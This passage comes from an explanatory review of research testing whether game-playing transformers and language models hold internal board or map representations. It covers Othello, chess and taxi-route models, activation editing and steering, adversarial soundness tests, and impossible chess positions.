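| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model failed the compression test for half of the states. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next move, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations.

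Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of this model's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't follow the real ones. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a control, they added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors didn't look like occasional mistakes in copying directions. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

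Detours had the same effect as in Othello. With random detours on 10% of moves, only 8% of the rides by the shortest-route model were valid. The random-walk model was much more robust. Even with detours on 75% of moves, 74% of its rides were valid when the detours were random and 51% when each detour was the legal move the model rated least likely.

### Random openings in chess

Poor performance in unfamiliar positions can have a different cause. Karvonen had the two chess networks from the editing experiments play 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish. In some games, play began after 20 random moves. In a separate control, a stronger level of Stockfish beat the weakest one in 81.2% of games with or without random openings, so random moves alone don't make the games more even.

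| Network | Wins from the normal start | Wins after 20 random moves | Wins after 20 random moves, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The larger network's win rate may have dropped from 70% to 17% because it was predicting weak play, rather than because it had only learned to follow familiar games. Its task is to predict the next move, not to win. Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the best prediction may be another weak move. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen checked this explanation with a probe that reads player strength from the activations. The probe separated weak from strong players with 90.5% accuracy in ordinary games, and it classified 99.4% of players as weak after random openings.

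Karvonen then steered the networks towards stronger play by subtracting their average activations in 2,000 games between weak players from their average in 2,000 games between strong players, and adding the difference to the activations during play. This restored about half of the lost win rate in the larger network and a little less in the smaller one. It had little effect in games from the normal start, raising the larger network's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%.

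About half of the loss came from an estimate of the players' strength rather than an inability to play the positions. The cause of the other half is unclear. The steering may be too crude to recover all of the networks' ability, or the networks may be worse at positions unlike those in their training data.

A network's estimate of the players' strength can explain bad moves but not illegal ones, because even weak players' games in the training data contain only legal moves. So an increase in illegal moves after random openings would be better evidence that the network has an incomplete representation of the rules or the board.

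### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found such an increase. They trained 24 chess models of the same size on six collections of games. For each collection, they trained some models to predict the actual next move and others to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. Half of the models also had to output the board.

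In the soundness test, each model played Black against an opponent that made only legal moves but chose them to cause an error. The strongest opponent looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, it adds up the probability the model would give to illegal replies, and it plays the move with the highest total. Each model played 1,000 games, each starting with ten moves from that model's training data. The table covers the 12 models that didn't have to output the board.

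| Training games | Next-move models: legal moves on test games | Next-move models: games with a forced error | All-moves models: legal moves on test games | All-moves models: games with a forced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100.0% | 95.39% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100.0% | 96.71% | 100.0% |
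| 8 million by chess engines | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The model that did best on test games, where 99.98% of its moves were legal, made an error in 95.1% of games against this opponent. Another 24 models built on the LLaMA design also failed.

The models have a token for the end of the game, and Balogh and Jelasity also count ending the game too early as an error, though it is less relevant to board tracking than an illegal move. Against a slightly simpler version of the opponent, the next-move model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly ended the game in 50.2%. In most of the other models, illegal moves were the main problem. Othello-GPT can't end a game early because it has no end-of-game token.

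Many models also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. This happened mainly to models trained on large collections to predict all legal moves, so it probably explains much of their high error rate. Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board, since such a board wouldn't depend on the length of the game. But models of this design learn a separate vector for each place in the list of moves, and the vectors for places after move 150 were never trained, so a model that used a board properly up to that point could still fail there.

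The next-move model trained on Lichess games seems the most robust, with errors in 48.1% of games. The simpler opponent forced errors much more often when games began with random legal moves, so this robustness depended partly on familiar openings.

| Opening | Games with a forced error | Games with an error against random legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | just under 39% | 11% |
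| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% |
| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

Half of the games contained an error after 60 random moves, even without an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play favours a few sensible moves and so tends to steer the game back to familiar positions. The Othello network trained on championship games also fits this description, since it played perfectly until someone else chose a move.

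A model that tries to move from an empty square or moves its opponent's piece very probably has the wrong board. More often, the models chose a piece with no legal move, for example because moving it wouldn't deal with a check, or made some other illegal move, such as putting the king next to the other king. These errors could come from a wrong board or from incomplete rules applied to the right one.

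Partial rules may do more harm in chess than in Othello. One complete line is enough to make an Othello move legal, wherever the other discs are. A chess move is legal only if no opposing piece can capture the king afterwards, which can depend on pieces far from the one that moved. Local rules therefore have to cover many more combinations in chess.

These results are consistent with the successful board edits. An edit experiment measures the average error over boards that nobody selected for being difficult, while soundness requires the right answer after every legal list of moves. The opponent searches for the worst cases, and a model with a very low average error can still fail on some of them. The opponent also tests the whole calculation, including how the model works out the board from the moves.

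### Probes at the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board a probe reads from their models has little or no influence on the predicted moves. This does seem to conflict with the edits. Their three main pieces of evidence were all based on linear probes at the last layer.

The first test used an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the model relied on that board, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves. The next-move model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 54.1% of games against this opponent, fewer than against an opponent that moved at random (67.3%). When the model made an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's mistaken board in only 14.4% of cases, so the mistaken board could explain few of them.

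Second, training a model to output the board as well as moves did not make it better at avoiding illegal moves. On the 10 million random games, this training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to 100.0%, but the opponent that looks for illegal moves still found one in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the training.

Third, they calculated which direction of change in the last layer's activations would most affect the probe's board and which would most affect the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles in every model.

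However, the last layer is a poor place to look for this influence, because the network may compute its moves from the board in the middle layers and store the two separately by the end. Similarly, if someone adds two numbers on paper, changing one of them afterwards doesn't change the written sum, even though the sum depended on it. We would therefore expect directions at right angles in the last layer whether or not the network had used the board earlier.

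In both Othello and chess networks, editing a single layer worked in the middle of the network but failed at the last layer. Karvonen's board probes were also most accurate before the last layer, at layer 6 of 8 in one network and layer 12 of 16 in the other.

The same point weakens the evidence from the models that were also trained to output the board. That training rewarded them for having the board available at the last layer, which is too late to use it to choose a move.

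The two sets of findings may therefore be compatible, but Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, so it remains unproven that their models use a board in the middle layers. Karvonen's method of deleting a piece from those layers would test this directly in the same 24 models. The illegal moves are a separate matter because finding them doesn't require a probe.

### The taxi model again, from the inside

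*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) shows how a model can have a faithful internal map and still make illegal moves. It re-analyses the taxi model that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks, examining its activations as well as its routes.

The researchers found a direction in the activations for each intersection by averaging the activations for rides at that intersection and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The directions also contained information about the streets. When the researchers translated each direction into predictions, they got exactly the legal moves for 99.4% of intersections.

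The model also passes an edit test much like the one for Othello. Beckmann and colleagues took rides in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They edited the activations at layer 11 to place the taxi at a different intersection, from which one move in another direction would reach the destination. The model's next move was correct for the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% when the edit used directions for random intersections. All the new positions were real intersections, so the test included nothing equivalent to an unreachable board.

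Yet the same model makes an illegal move in 8.5% of rides between distant points. Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to interference. The model has directions for 4,516 intersections, but they lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48.1° on average. At that angle, a signal of strength 1 for the true intersection also produces a signal of about 0.67 for the neighbour. Noise that favours the neighbour by more than 0.33 then makes the wrong intersection the strongest. If the true signal is half as strong, half as much noise is enough to cause the error.

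The signal weakens in rides unlike those in training. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the strange map. The worst positions come after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. These make up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the test, but they account for 57.4% of the test's illegal moves.

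Most such slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two of them, its next move is still legal, and it can use its record of earlier positions to recover. Othello networks similarly tend to group boards with the same legal moves, which Vafa, Chang and colleagues treated in 2025 as a sign that the networks lacked a full model of the board. The taxi model has an accurate map as well as this grouping, and the grouping makes its mistakes less harmful.

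Beckmann and colleagues also found that, at least for this model, the low compression score came from errors in continuing the routes rather than from a failure to recognise the same place. They examined 146 pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The model's activations gave the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, when the continuations led into long and unfamiliar rides. When the researchers kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still gave the shared intersection correctly in 99.8% of cases.

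If interference causes the errors, strengthening the signal for the true position should reduce them. The researchers strengthened that signal at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Unedited model | With a stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Distant destinations: rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detours: rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

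This removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, which strongly supports the explanation. But it closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score with detours and about a third of the gap in compression. Some of the remaining errors may come from noise, which a stronger signal doesn't remove. For the rides between distant points, clearing the noise at layer 18 just before an illegal move removed 63% to 90% of the probability on illegal moves, depending on the type of failure.

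The defence applies only to the random-walk model. In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Those models seem to encode the general direction of the destination but no reliable map, so the original conclusion still looks right for them.

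## Impossible positions given to a model as input

Othello-GPT takes only moves as input, so a researcher has to edit its activations to give it an impossible board. If a model takes the board position as input, the researcher can give it an impossible position directly.

Giving the model an impossible position as input removes most of the doubts about artificial activations, because the network computes its activations from the input in the normal way. The researcher doesn't edit them partway through, so no trace of a different game remains and there is no layer or edit strength to choose. The activations may still be unusual because the position is impossible.

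However, this test can't show whether a network works out the board state from a list of moves, because the input already contains the board. Like a board edit, it tests only the step from a board to its legal moves. On ordinary positions, a network might find legal moves partly by recognising familiar boards, which is harder to do with an impossible position.

### A network that reads chess positions

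In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose a chess move from a single position, without the game that led to it. The input is a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, "4K3" is a row with only a white king, on the fifth square. FEN also records whose turn it is and which castling moves remain available. The network gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and it can choose an illegal one.

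The training data began as about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and promotes to another piece.

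They then tested the network on two sets of ordinary positions and six sets of unfamiliar ones. In the last set, White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, while Black has only a king.

| Positions | Reachable in chess? | Legal moves | Engine's first choice | Engine's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | Yes | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | Yes | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
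| Puzzles with promoted pieces | Yes | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | Yes | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | Yes | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | At most 3 of 959 | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| All shuffled starting positions | No | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | Some | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

### Which of these positions are impossible

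The three sets with promoted pieces come from real games, so their positions are reachable. They are out of distribution because the training data contains nothing like them.

Nearly all the starting positions in Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, are unreachable in ordinary chess. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces but keeps the pawns in their usual places. Pawns never move backwards, so a pawn on its starting square has never moved. If no pawn has moved, the bishops can't leave c1 and f1, the king and queen are stuck between them, and each rook can only change places with the knight beside it. Ordinary chess can therefore produce only four orders of the back row, including the normal one.

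The set with many knights mixes reachable and impossible boards. A player starts with two knights and eight pawns that can promote, so they can have at most ten knights. Each rook beyond the second also uses up a pawn, which lowers the limit to nine knights with three rooks and eight with four. The set can contain 39 combinations of rooks and knights, and 18 of them break these limits.

Mészáros and colleagues report only one legal-move rate for the whole set. If all 39 combinations were equally common, about 460 of the 1,000 boards would be impossible. The network made 98 illegal moves, so even if all of them were on impossible boards, it would have made a legal move on almost four fifths of those boards.

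### What the legal moves show

The network made legal moves about as often on the shuffled starting positions, which are almost all impossible, as on the reachable positions with extra pieces. This is only weak evidence that reachability makes little difference, because the starting positions are an easy test. Every pawn can legally advance one or two squares in all of them, so a network that always moved the d-pawn to d4 would score 100% without using the back row.

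In the 959 Chess960 positions, the network advanced a pawn 851 times, made a legal knight move 74 times, and made an illegal move 34 times. Nearly a third of the 108 moves that were not pawn advances were illegal. The overall legal-move rate of 96.5% is therefore poor evidence that the network can apply the rules to a shuffled back row.

The boards with many knights are better evidence because no one move would be legal on most of them, so the network has to find a white piece and a square it can move to. However, these boards don't test pins, one of the hardest parts of the rules. A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its own king to capture. Black has only a king here, so it can't pin anything. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, all four of the network's illegal moves involved pinned pieces, although it handled pins correctly in 338 of 342 positions.

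Like the line rules in Othello, the rules for moving a knight depend on only a few squares, which look the same on a possible board and an impossible one. The results suggest that the network has learned rules of this kind and can usually apply them to new combinations of pieces.

### Knowing the rules and playing well

On the boards with many knights, only 2% of the network's moves matched the engine's first choice. White might have 60 or 70 legal moves on a typical board of this kind, so random legal moves would match it about as often. The network usually made legal moves, but it showed almost no sign of choosing among them as the engine does.

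How often a player's move matches the engine's depends on the number of good moves available as well as on the player's skill. Each puzzle normally has only one good move, so any competent player is more likely to match the engine. A starting position has several reasonable moves, so a good player may often disagree with the engine's first choice. It also has at most 20 legal moves, which makes it easy to choose one of the engine's top ten.

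Whole games give a clearer comparison. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related engine. White's starting position in Horde is impossible in ordinary chess, yet 94.7% of the network's moves as White and 97.2% of its moves as Black were legal. The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, likewise concludes that the network follows rules reliably but has more limited strategic ability.

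### Language models and unfamiliar notation

General language models can also take chess positions as input, but they are trained on much less FEN than a network with over 500 million training examples. When they fail, it is harder to tell whether they haven't learned the rules or have parsed the FEN incorrectly.

An early test used lists of moves instead of FEN. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, told GPT-4 that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, then asked whether four-move openings were legal. This starting position is unreachable in ordinary chess, for the same reason that most Chess960 positions are. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% with the normal start to 53.6% with the swapped one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, so misreading the swap doesn't explain the drop. But it had to work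 out the board from the moves as well as apply the rules, and the test can't separate errors in one step from errors in the other. The result is also more than three years old, and later models are much stronger.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would judge a position the same way after the board was rotated 180 degrees. They used 500 positions without pawns, the only pieces that cannot move backward, so the rotation changes nothing important except castling. Most of the rotated positions are probably reachable, since the other pieces can move back and forth, but Hu and colleagues did not check this.

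The models had to score how far ahead White was, or give no score if the position was illegal or they were uncertain. The most consistent model's scores for the two versions were within about the value of a knight of each other in 10.6% of the pairs. Across the six models, 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions received no score, compared with 355 before the rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases, the model labeled a legal position illegal.

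The models' explanations suggest that they often misread the text. In 818 cases, they counted more than one king for the same side, although each side had exactly one. A white king on e1 appears as "4K3" at the end of a FEN board. After the board is rotated by 180 degrees, the king is on d8 and appears as "3K4" at the beginning, where Black's pieces usually are. A model that misreads the position can't apply the rules to the right board, even if it has learned them well.

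Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal positions, with faults such as two white kings or a pawn on the first row. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them. A high rejection rate can be misleading if a model also rejects legal positions. Grok 4.1 Fast rejected only 55.6% of the illegal positions but refused to score at least one position in 387 of the 500 rotated pairs. The task also differs from the one in the Othello experiments, where the correct response to an unreachable board is to give its legal moves.

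### Illegal moves on randomly filled boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, came closer to that task. They asked language models for the best move in 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions after ten random moves by each side, and 500 boards with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random. Some of the random boards are impossible, but Pleiss and colleagues did not separate these from the reachable ones.

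| Model | Illegal moves, openings | Illegal moves, after random play | Illegal moves, random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on random boards includes answers that the researchers' length limit cut off. Excluding those answers, the rate was 54.3%. The GPT-5 rates come from a second notation in which every model also had to give its move, and they differ slightly from the GPT-5 rates in the main notation.

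Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models generalise poorly, because the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which makes most moves illegal.

Check explains nearly all the errors GPT-5 made with moderate reasoning. It made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards with a check but only 0.9% of those without one. So it could usually apply the ordinary rules of movement to a very strange board, and its main weakness was noticing or answering a check. For the other models, check explains only part of the increase in illegal moves. GPT-4o, for example, made illegal moves in 32.7% of the positions without a check that came from random play, and in 51.7% of the random boards without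 one.

GPT-5 reasoned at greater length on these boards, generating an average of about 17,000 tokens for a random board and 3,400 for an opening. The notation may also be part of the problem. Language models divide text into chunks that are common in their training data, and Pleiss and colleagues point out that an unusual FEN string may break into unfamiliar fragments. They did not test other ways of describing the board, so their results can't distinguish this effect from a failure to apply the rules.

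Human chess players also depend on familiarity. Masters who see a position from a real game for five seconds can rebuild it from memory far better than weaker players, but their advantage disappeared when Chase and Simon used random arrangements in 1973, as *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* recounts. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* summarises Chase and Simon's explanation that experts remember a position as a few large chunks of pieces, which shuffling destroys. Later studies, including Gobet and Simon's in 1996, found that experts keep a small advantage on random positions. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reaches the same conclusion from a meta-analysis and suggests that some small chunks survive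 by chance. A master who can't remember a random position still knows how a knight moves, so poor performance on a strange board can reflect lost familiarity rather than ignorance of the rules. Pleiss and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity should slow people down but not make them break the rules more often, and cite an experiment in which unfamiliar piece symbols slowed players while their error rates stayed below 1%. However, nobody has tested people on the same random boards as the models.

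### Newer models, changed rules and reconstructed games

The newest model in the tests on random boards came out in February 2026, and most of the models did little or no reasoning. Newer models can have very low error rates in other chess tests. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash made illegal moves 0.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.5%. These rates don't show how the same models would do on random boards, since Gemini 3 Flash also had an error rate of 0.2% on openings but failed on half of the random boards. A fair test of a current model would let it reason at length, describe the board in more than one format, and group the boards by whether a legal game can reach them and whether the player to move is in check.

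Another approach keeps the position and changes the rules. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, tests models on atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. It uses 200 positions chosen because the ordinary and atomic rules favour different moves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose moves that reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones. The text of each position was the same under both sets of rules, so misreading unfamiliar notation can't easily explain the gap. In their written reasoning, the models often applied the new rule correctly to part of the position but did not use the result to choose the move. They failed more at strategy than at legality, and the choice of positions made a conflict with familiar play especially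 likely.

A model can also know which moves are legal in a position without being able to tell whether a legal game could reach that position. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested a related skill by asking GPT-6 Astra to reconstruct the moves that led to a given position. The model failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks because the model had failed on them, so these rates overstate how often it fails on such problems in general.

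One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why this kind of reasoning is difficult. The task was to find a game of exactly 45 moves, counting each player's moves separately, that ended in a given position. The model's answer was a game of 47 moves, with the explanation that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop's path. In the 45-move solution, the bishop crosses g6 before the pawn gets there.
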